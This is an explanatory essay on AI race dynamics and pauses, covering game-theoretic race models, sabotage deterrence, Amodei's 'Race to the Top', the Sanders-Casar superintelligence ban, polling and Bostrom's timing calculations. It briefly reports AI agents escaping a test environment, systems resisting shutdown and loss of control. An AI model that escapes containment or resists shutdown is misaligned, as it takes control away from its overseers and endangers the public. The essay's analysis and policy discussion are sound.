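Building first can be the safer choice for a builder that already has a long lead, can probably control what it builds, and faces a rival that would certainly build something worse. Few builders are in that position. The case for hurrying sounds most urgent in a close race, but that is also when builders gain the most from cutting corners. A country that looks likely to win also gives its rivals a reason to attack.

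### The argument for racing

People who want to be first usually offer three premises:

1. Somebody will build a superintelligence soon, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain decisive influence over everyone else.
3. We are more careful than our rivals, or better governed.

They conclude that we should build it first.

The prediction that somebody will build it assumes only that making the machine is feasible and that nobody can stop everyone from doing so. The comparison with rivals is about trust. It treats care and good government as one quality, although care makes loss of control less likely and good government makes a power grab less likely. The argument also assumes, often without its advocates saying so, that the winner can control what it has built, since otherwise it hardly matters who finished first.

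The argument has powerful supporters in the United States. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an August 2026 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, who wants "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used the argument in October 2025 against the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the think tank cited Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, which the company's chief executive had announced with more than $53 billion in backing. The think tank warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

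*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the security argument for racing, which holds that a country is safer if it races ahead without safety measures, because stopping for checks leaves it vulnerable. Advocates can draw on the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a great imbalance of power prevents wars because the stronger side gets what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. The argument is serious, partly because it doesn't require the winner to be especially virtuous. But it assumes that one side is already far ahead, and a race may first create a period when nobody is sure who is stronger. Rendall and colleagues think such uncertainty is dangerous because AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, and two countries might go to war with each expecting to win.

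The other premises are also open to doubt. Alibaba's plan shows that a Chinese company wants superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race for it. If the United States races because it assumes that China is a rival, it might therefore turn China into one.

The winner may also gain less influence than racers expect, which would make coming second bearable. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, either by finding a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers or by making a perfect missile defence possible. But the political scientist James Fearon thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead brief.

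### A race between two teams

Suppose that a rival really will build a superintelligence and that the winner really will dominate. Racing might still be dangerous, because it changes how carefully everyone works. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe this with a simple model:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
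- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e, from 0 to 1, measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

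Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Take two teams with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. Both start with complete safety, and one considers cutting its safety by 0.01:

- The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which is 1 at this point, so the team gains about 0.0067.
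- The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra 0.01 chance of causing a disaster. This costs it 0.005.

The cut pays, so both teams make it, and then they make another. As s falls, winning becomes less valuable, and the gain from another cut shrinks to 0.005 when s reaches 0.75. The teams stop there, with a 25% chance of disaster. The general formula, whenever it gives a number below 1, is:

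s = µ / (e × n)

Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed completely safe, but the winner's AI now fails a quarter of the time.

More enmity raises the danger because a team gains more by taking victory away from a rival. More teams raise it because each has less to lose. In a race of five, a team would have won only a fifth of the time anyway, so the same cut costs it 0.002 instead of 0.005, and safety falls to 0.3. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1.5:

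| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Adding teams can reduce the risk rather than increase it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

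### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Knowledge raises the risk in every row of the table. A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win if it is careful, so it takes more risks. With two teams and e = 1, a team that knows its capability is 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while one that knows its capability is 0.4 chooses 0.2.

When everybody knows everything, the danger depends on the capability gap between the top two. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2, the runner-up's is 1.0, and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.7, which is far better for it than losing. So the leader has to reduce its safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile, which happens at 0.2. The runner-up could then win only by giving up safety altogether, and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided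 by e, up to a maximum of 1.

This formula provides the best argument for getting far ahead, since a leader with a gap of 1 or more could be completely safe without losing the race. But it also undermines the premise that "we are more careful". All the teams in the model have the same motives, and their safety differs only because of their capabilities and what they know. A builder's care therefore depends partly on its position. A company that works carefully with a two-year lead may not be as careful if its lead shrinks to two weeks.

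Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that each team chooses its level of safety once, but a real company may become more cautious when its system misbehaves, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026. They also assume that any team can have complete safety if it accepts a lower score, and nobody knows whether that is true of a team building a superintelligence.

### What later models change

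In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Team 1 wins with probability:

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the teams' scores, and m is the race's "decisiveness", which measures how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99% chance if m is 50.

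With this change, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m is high. In an example with strong enmity, it becomes riskier when m rises above about 6. States compete more recklessly when they learn they are close in capability, and less recklessly when they learn they are far apart. If small leads rarely decide the race, states gain less by cutting corners, and the calming effect is larger.

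Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He wanted the Americans to think they had lost the missile race, but they couldn't see the real numbers, so they feared they were behind and hurried. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so the truth would probably have calmed the race. In contrast, when the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, the Americans sped up a satellite project they had let fall behind schedule. These few chosen examples show that both effects are possible, but not which is more common.

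Whether openness about progress makes an AI race safer may depend on what kind of work remains. Rendall and colleagues note that developers have steadily improved performance for at least a decade by using more data and computing power. If that continues all the way to superintelligence, small leads could be decisive, and publishing developers' relative positions might make the race more dangerous. If superintelligence needs an unpredictable discovery, openness is more likely to help.

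*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which a state can use a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. In the model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile state takes the risk while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This weakens the case for a long lead, because a leader that pulls ahead may make its rival more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support, since people who were losing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to what their opponents had just done. But people in an experiment may not behave as governments would.

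Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. To use invented figures, suppose that two states use a weak version of a technology with a 5% risk of disaster because the powerful version has a 25% risk. Researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 15%, and both states decide that it is now worth using. Each state now takes three times the risk it took before. The effect is familiar from drivers who speed up when they have better brakes, and it disappears once the powerful version is safe enough.

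### When disaster is worse than defeat

Armstrong and colleagues treat a disaster as no worse than a complete defeat. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption in a model of two states, each of which either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses is slower, but its system is certain to be safe. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when:

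C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1

C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, and s, the safety of a racing state, is 0.85. σ is the uncertainty about who would win, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than that, both race. A similar formula gives a second threshold of about 8.9, above which each state pauses whatever its rival does. Between the two thresholds, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause, a situation game theorists call an assurance game.

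The best choice changes if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both pause, and C is 2. The leader should now pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard should race, because pausing would almost certainly mean losing and it doesn't fear catastrophe enough to accept that. A leader's caution can therefore encourage the laggard to take the risk, as in the work of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

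Roussel and colleagues show that racing isn't always in a state's interest, but their model's assumptions favor pausing. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its caution guarantees that its superintelligence is perfectly safe. If a pause only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, it would be much less attractive. The paper also hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

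Some argue that governments' fear of catastrophe has grown since 2023, citing opinion polls, new safety institutes and an executive order by President Biden. The order is weak evidence of a lasting change, since Trump abolished Biden's safety review and later created a similar one. Leaders' beliefs about C also matter in the model, and two leaders may disagree widely about it.

### Racing to the top

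In his November 2026 essay, Amodei distinguishes his strategy from a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is for a company to show that responsible practices are possible and use something like market pressure to spread them. The company would publish its safety methods so that others can adopt them, attract good people with its practices so that competitors have to match them, and publish detailed risk analyses so that the public can oversee the industry better.

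He gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few people have done this, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why this could matter. Suppose each unit of safety costs a team only k units of score, because responsible practices bring in recruits and customers. The equilibrium becomes:

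s = µ / (k × e × n)

In the example with two teams and a 25% chance of disaster, k was 1. If good practice won back a quarter of what teams give up for safety, k would be 0.75, s would rise to 1, and neither team would cut corners. But this works only for practices that recruits and customers can see and care about. They may notice a published safety policy, but they are less likely to notice three extra months spent studying a model's hidden goals.

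Amodei admits that the strategy has "a real tension". A leading company does more to raise other companies' safety standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. If Anthropic improves everyone's safety methods while shortening the time everyone has to use them, it may leave the world no safer. He acknowledges many mistakes but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages others to do both. This is a bad bargain if Anthropic's standard is "still woefully inadequate", as he believes. He adds that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully than from first place.

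This objection is more serious than the common complaint that Anthropic breaks its promises. Even if every company copied Anthropic perfectly, they would be copying a company that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave a D+ for existential safety. The strategy needs somebody to know which practices are good enough, and the market can't provide that knowledge. Mowshowitz also wonders whether some candidates praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turn down. But he thinks the effect is usually good, and even inadequate practices can be better than none.

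The Race to the Top is mainly an argument about how companies influence one another, and it doesn't require anyone to reach superintelligence first. Amodei applies the racing argument only to countries, writing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racer's beliefs for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them.

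They argue that a race between countries makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments are rational and know this. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects those who have it to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". For this to happen, progress would have to be very fast near the end, since otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. But each of these assumptions also makes racing more dangerous.

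If superintelligence would let the United States overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China has a strong reason to stop the American project before it is finished. It might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping to avoid nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a simulation game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

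They think a country could escape this danger in only three ways:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing, and the country would have no reason to race either.
- It might keep its progress secret. This is unlikely for a project that needs huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, especially since the Manhattan Project itself leaked to the Soviet Union.
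- Its rivals might think they could still win. But that requires a close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying doesn't make racing safer either. Rivals who can steal the models can keep up, so racing gains the leader nothing, and rivals who can't steal them have more reason to attack.

The same beliefs make losing control more dangerous. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it. And if its abilities grew very suddenly, control methods that worked on weaker systems might fail before anyone could develop better ones. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, only that it is more likely if superintelligence arrives as suddenly as the racing argument requires.

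Even a superintelligence under human control could enable a power grab at home, so a project meant to save liberal democracy from a foreign dictator might end it instead.

Katzke and Futerman offer an example in which racing is still rational. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk instead of a 20% risk. The example leaves out war, however, and if the project also had a 15% chance of provoking a disastrous one, the total risk of building would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.85), or 23.5%, and waiting would be better. Waiting becomes the better choice once the risk of war exceeds about 11%. Nobody can estimate that risk so precisely, but anyone who recommends racing has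 to explain why it is below that level.

Racers could reply that they don't need such extreme beliefs. Perhaps superintelligence will arrive gradually and give its owner a large economic advantage without the power to defeat nuclear states. China would then have less reason to attack, and people would have more time to correct mistakes. This is a reasonable reply, but the assumptions that make racing less dangerous also make being first much less important. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a general lead in technology, which the United States could seek without this kind of race.

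### Would rivals sabotage the winner?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a policy on the danger that rivals will attack a country's AI project. They argue that a country faces destruction whether a rival loses control of a superintelligence it has built or keeps control and uses it as a weapon, so superpowers will disable threatening AI projects rather than wait to see which happens. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" that kept nuclear powers from attacking one another. They expect that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically lead to "extreme escalation".

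*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how this might work. Countries could begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting a rival's models, and in extreme cases they could destroy data centres or the factories that supply chips. They may never need to attack, because a credible threat of sabotage could be enough to deter each country from provocative projects. Such sabotage has precedents. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's atomic programme, and the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's.

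If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, the argument for racing fails even for a trustworthy country that can align its AI, because its rivals would not let it finish. Deterrence would also do some good even if the governments were not friendly. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it a promising alternative to racing because it would slow both sides down.

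But they also point out that threats can lead to military escalation. Several features of AI increase this risk. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked before retaliating, but under MAIM a country has to act before its rival finishes, relying on intelligence about the rival's progress. It could attack a project that was years from success, or miss one that was close. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether the researchers inside have just discovered a much better training method.

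*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be sufficiently able to sabotage it. But the visibility that makes the threat of sabotage credible would also show two close rivals how close they are, which Emery-Xu and colleagues find dangerous when small leads are decisive. The threat might reduce that danger by making victory seem impossible, but only if both sides believed it.

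The ability to sabotage may not last either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible, and AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattack. A country that wanted to stop its rival could then threaten it only with missiles. Since more capable AI could cause both changes, deterrence might be most dangerous just as superintelligence came within reach.

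## Should development stop until safety is shown, and for how long?

Nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe, which is a good reason not to build one yet. But during a halt, people would go on dying of diseases that a friendly AI might have cured. How long a halt should last depends on how much safer the technology becomes in the meantime and on whose lives count. It also matters whether the halt would bind careless builders, since a halt that stopped only careful builders could leave everyone worse off.

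### Who has to prove what

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to show a regulator that the medicine is safe enough. People who want to halt AI development would apply the same rule to superintelligence. The rule matters most when evidence is thin. Nobody can prove whether the first superintelligence would be friendly, so work would stop if the builders had to prove that it would be, and continue if the critics had to prove that it wouldn't.

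There are good reasons to make the builders show that their systems are safe. A mistaken launch, unlike a mistaken halt, may be impossible to correct. A company that launched a superintelligence would also endanger billions of people who, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, had not agreed to the risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, asks for the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population". He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition.

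Builders must still be able to meet the burden of proof. Regulators don't demand certainty about medicines, and no checking procedure works for every possible AI. If "safe" meant "proven harmless", a halt until safety was shown would be permanent. Anyone who proposes a halt therefore has to explain what evidence would end it and who would judge that evidence.

### A conditional ban and a permanent one

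The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would end only once there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont cites both conditions in a bill about data centres, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

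The first condition is about whether a system can be checked before its release, and the second is about consent. The latest AI Impacts survey showed that science is a long way from meeting the first. But "broad" and "strong" are vague, and neither condition mentions the builder. People might accept that a superintelligence would be safe and still not want a particular company to own it, so "buy-in" would protect them only if somebody also asked them about the owner.

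Sanders then went further. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. As Sanders and Casar explain in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it contains a permanent ban on superintelligence and a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI:

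| Measure | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public support |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Only a new law |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Development of advanced AI | A working federal regulator with clear rules and a way to review models |
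| Sanders's data centre bill | Construction of new data centres | A law protecting the public from AI's dangers |

Only the Statement fits the idea of stopping until safety is shown. The pause in the Sanders bill would end when a regulator was ready, which could happen within a year or two even if no one had learned how to align a superintelligence. The ban would remain even if every scientist agreed that some design was safe. Sparrow, who objects to living under any master, might welcome such a lasting ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would have less reason to welcome it, because they want people to build superintelligence eventually.

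The wording of the ban also changed in September. The first summary defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under the first wording, a prosecutor could have argued that the ban covered Astra. The later version, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applies to AI that "exceeds" humans across "most domains".

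Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity. This is the danger people most want to avoid, but nobody could safely test for it, and once a system had the capability it would be too late to forbid building it, so officials would need to act on earlier signs. Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This is a more useful place to draw a line because inspectors could look for it before a superintelligence existed.

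Under Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence, individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to operate. A new federal department would monitor the most advanced models and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to their old pledges to pause (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). A law would also weaken Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, because its American competitors would have to stop too.

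The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it remains in committee. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Trump told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence", although he seems to have been using the word as a new name for AI in general.

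### Do people want a halt?

Americans are worried about the speed of AI development, but the number who want a halt depends on what else a pollster offers them:

| Poll (2026) | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September | Supporting or opposing a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | Pausing powerful AI until its safety can be assessed, slowing it for the same purpose, keeping the present pace, or speeding up | 30% pause, 47% slow, 14% same pace, 5% faster |
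| AP-NORC, October | Calling AI development "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The first result comes from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the second from El Balad's Arabic report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, and the third from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

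The first two polls may disagree less than they seem to. Data for Progress asked likely voters about one proposal, so people who would rather slow AI down could only support or oppose it. If everyone in Quinnipiac's "pause" group supported the bill, along with four-fifths of the "slow" group, support would come to about 68%. The Data for Progress poll also asked about the pause and the ban together, so its results don't show which of them people liked. Even among Republicans, 63% backed the proposal.

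When people can choose a slowdown, most prefer it to a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a mid-September poll, in which very few people wanted AI development to stop completely. 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China. But only 19% wanted to continue at the present speed or faster. If the Statement's "strong public buy-in" means support for continuing now without a slowdown, builders don't have it in the United States, and these polls don't cover other countries.

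### The cost of never building it

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects that not building a superintelligence isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine improves enormously. He answers the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it by saying that one could equally claim "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some people do.

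His simplest calculation counts only people who are alive now, and it compares launching at once with never launching:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. This is global life expectancy, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30, with the difference rounded.
2. With a friendly superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for about 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.
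3. Suppose that launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. It raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. A person who cared only about the expected length of their own life should therefore accept a 90% chance that everyone dies at once.

The result depends on the enormous prize. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom also allows for better lives as well as longer ones:

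x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after a successful launch, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death. If the 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

Bostrom considers the figure of 1,400 conservative because it doesn't account for a drop in accidents or for more exotic ways of prolonging life. But he also assumes that a successful launch benefits everyone, which leaves out the power grab. Even if the controllers gave the new medicine to only half of humanity and left the rest as they were, the limit would still be about 94%. The calculation is therefore almost useless for choosing between builders.

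### When another year is worth it

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom supposes that research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at their usual rate. His condition for waiting a little longer comes down to:

r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the reduction in risk from continued research, where p is the present chance of disaster and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The right side is roughly the share of people who would die in the meantime, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have saved them. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400.

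Suppose that a year's research removes a tenth of the risk. The builder should then wait another year if the risk is above about 19%, and launch if it is below that. At a risk of 50%, waiting lowers the risk by about five percentage points, while the loss from the delay is equivalent to a little over one point. At a risk of 10%, waiting lowers the risk by only about one point, and the loss is equivalent to about two.

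From a starting risk p₀, the best waiting time is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this gives zero or less, the builder should launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
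| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when the risk is high and research is fairly slow but still useful. A long wait is unnecessary if research is fast, and waiting is often pointless if research is very slow. A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, which is 19% in the second column and 1% in the last.

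Even within Bostrom's own framework, these waits are too short. If 2.5% of people died each year, about 200 million would die in the next year, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The average person has decades left to live, but most deaths come late in that period, so fewer people would die in the first years of a delay than a constant rate implies. With the actual death rate and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, instead of 19%. That threshold would rise as the people now alive grew older.

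Bostrom tests other changes to the model. If people care less about distant years than near ones, they should generally wait longer, because most of the benefit lies far in the future. If life afterwards would be much better, they should hurry. He also accounts for caution, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. But when he applies a level of caution taken from health economics to the simplest calculation, the limit falls only from 97% to about 93%.

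### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that builders should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pause before deploying it widely.

His reason is that researchers learn most from the real system. Once they have it, they can examine it, test it under restrictions and use its abilities to speed up safety research. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about another year, then to return to its earlier rate for several years and finally become very slow. The best pause in his examples often lasts a few months or a few years. In some examples, it is also best to speed up development beforehand. Under one set of assumptions, AGI would normally take five years, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

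Bostrom also considers a builder who doesn't know how dangerous its system is. In this version, a system with a 20% chance of causing disaster fails each test 20% of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, because it keeps failing, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The builder should therefore not fix a launch date in advance, but launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

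One serious difficulty with this advice is that it requires the AI to be safely contained before launch. In Bostrom's model, the AI can cause extinction only when someone launches it. In one version he doubles the ordinary death rate during the pause to allow for a more dangerous world, but he doesn't allow for the system escaping from the people studying it. If a much more capable system got out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the builder would have gone through the critical try before the careful part of the plan had begun.

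The other difficulty is competition. Bostrom says that leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals. He likes the idea of a leader using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But if the safety work needs a pause of several years, the lead may run out long before the work is finished. A developer that hurried to build a capable system before pausing would then need its rivals to pause too, and its hurry would have left less time to arrange this.

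### The people the calculation leaves out

In his analysis, Bostrom counts only existing people and leaves the interests of future generations "for future work". He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether digital minds matter morally and whether we live in a simulation. He concludes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

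Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom argue for recklessness and then disown the conclusion, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. The accusation is a little unfair, since Bostrom puts the limitation in his subtitle. But "swift to harbor" is practical advice, and readers may remember it and forget whom the calculation excludes.

Counting future people can reverse the result. Suppose extinction would prevent the lives of ten future people for every person now alive, or about 80 billion people, and each of them counts as much as an existing person. That is six centuries of births at roughly today's rate. People would still die waiting during a delay, but the loss from a disaster would now be eleven times as large. In the example where research removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to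 about 2%, instead of 19%, even with Bostrom's exaggerated death rate. Bostrom himself notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower the risk of extinction.

Someone who rejects duties to people who may never exist must still consider what existing people want. Bostrom notes that an old man might accept a later AI launch for his grandchildren's sake, but that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, who need an early one, so these wishes may roughly cancel out. This is reasonable for relatives who are already alive. But people also want their children to have children and humanity to continue, and these wishes don't cancel out, because extinction would frustrate them and a delay would not.

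Suppose a woman values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of her own life, and ignore the other ways in which humanity might die out. Never launching is then worth 40 + 1,400 years to her, and a successful launch is worth 1,400 + 1,400. The highest risk she should accept falls from 97% to 49%. If she values survival ten times as much, it falls to about 9%. Bostrom's 97% therefore depends on assuming that people place no value on humanity's survival beyond their own lifespans, which many would reject. Häggström suspects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a thousand-year life.

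The comparison with surgery is also weaker than it looks. A surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed, and the operation doesn't endanger other patients. Launching a superintelligence would be more like operating on everyone at once, including healthy people who had refused. Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as some philosophers would, favours hurrying. This is a serious argument, but people whose interests differ in this way would disagree about when to launch, which is why Häggström finds it so troubling that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

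A dying patient hasn't consented to a ban on AI development, just as other people haven't consented to the risks of a launch. Her lack of consent is a good reason to make a halt no longer than necessary. But a ban would leave her with the illness she already has, while a launch could kill people who would otherwise have lived for decades. Most people think imposing a new danger on someone needs a stronger justification than withholding an uncertain cure.

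### What could go wrong with a halt

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. People might pause too early, decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Officials might write rules that add paperwork without improving safety. Enforcing a ban might require so much surveillance that it pushed the world towards totalitarianism. He doesn't estimate how likely these harms are, so the list can't show that a halt would do more harm than good. But three of his objections recur in most arguments about a halt, and they affect how anyone should design one.

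One risk of a long halt is that unused computing power would pile up. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. After a ten-year halt, the same budget would buy 32 times as much, and builders might also have discovered better algorithms. They could then make an advance in one leap that would otherwise have come in five steps, with a chance to learn from each. The problem of having to get safety right on the first try would be at its worst, because the tested systems would be so much weaker than the next one.

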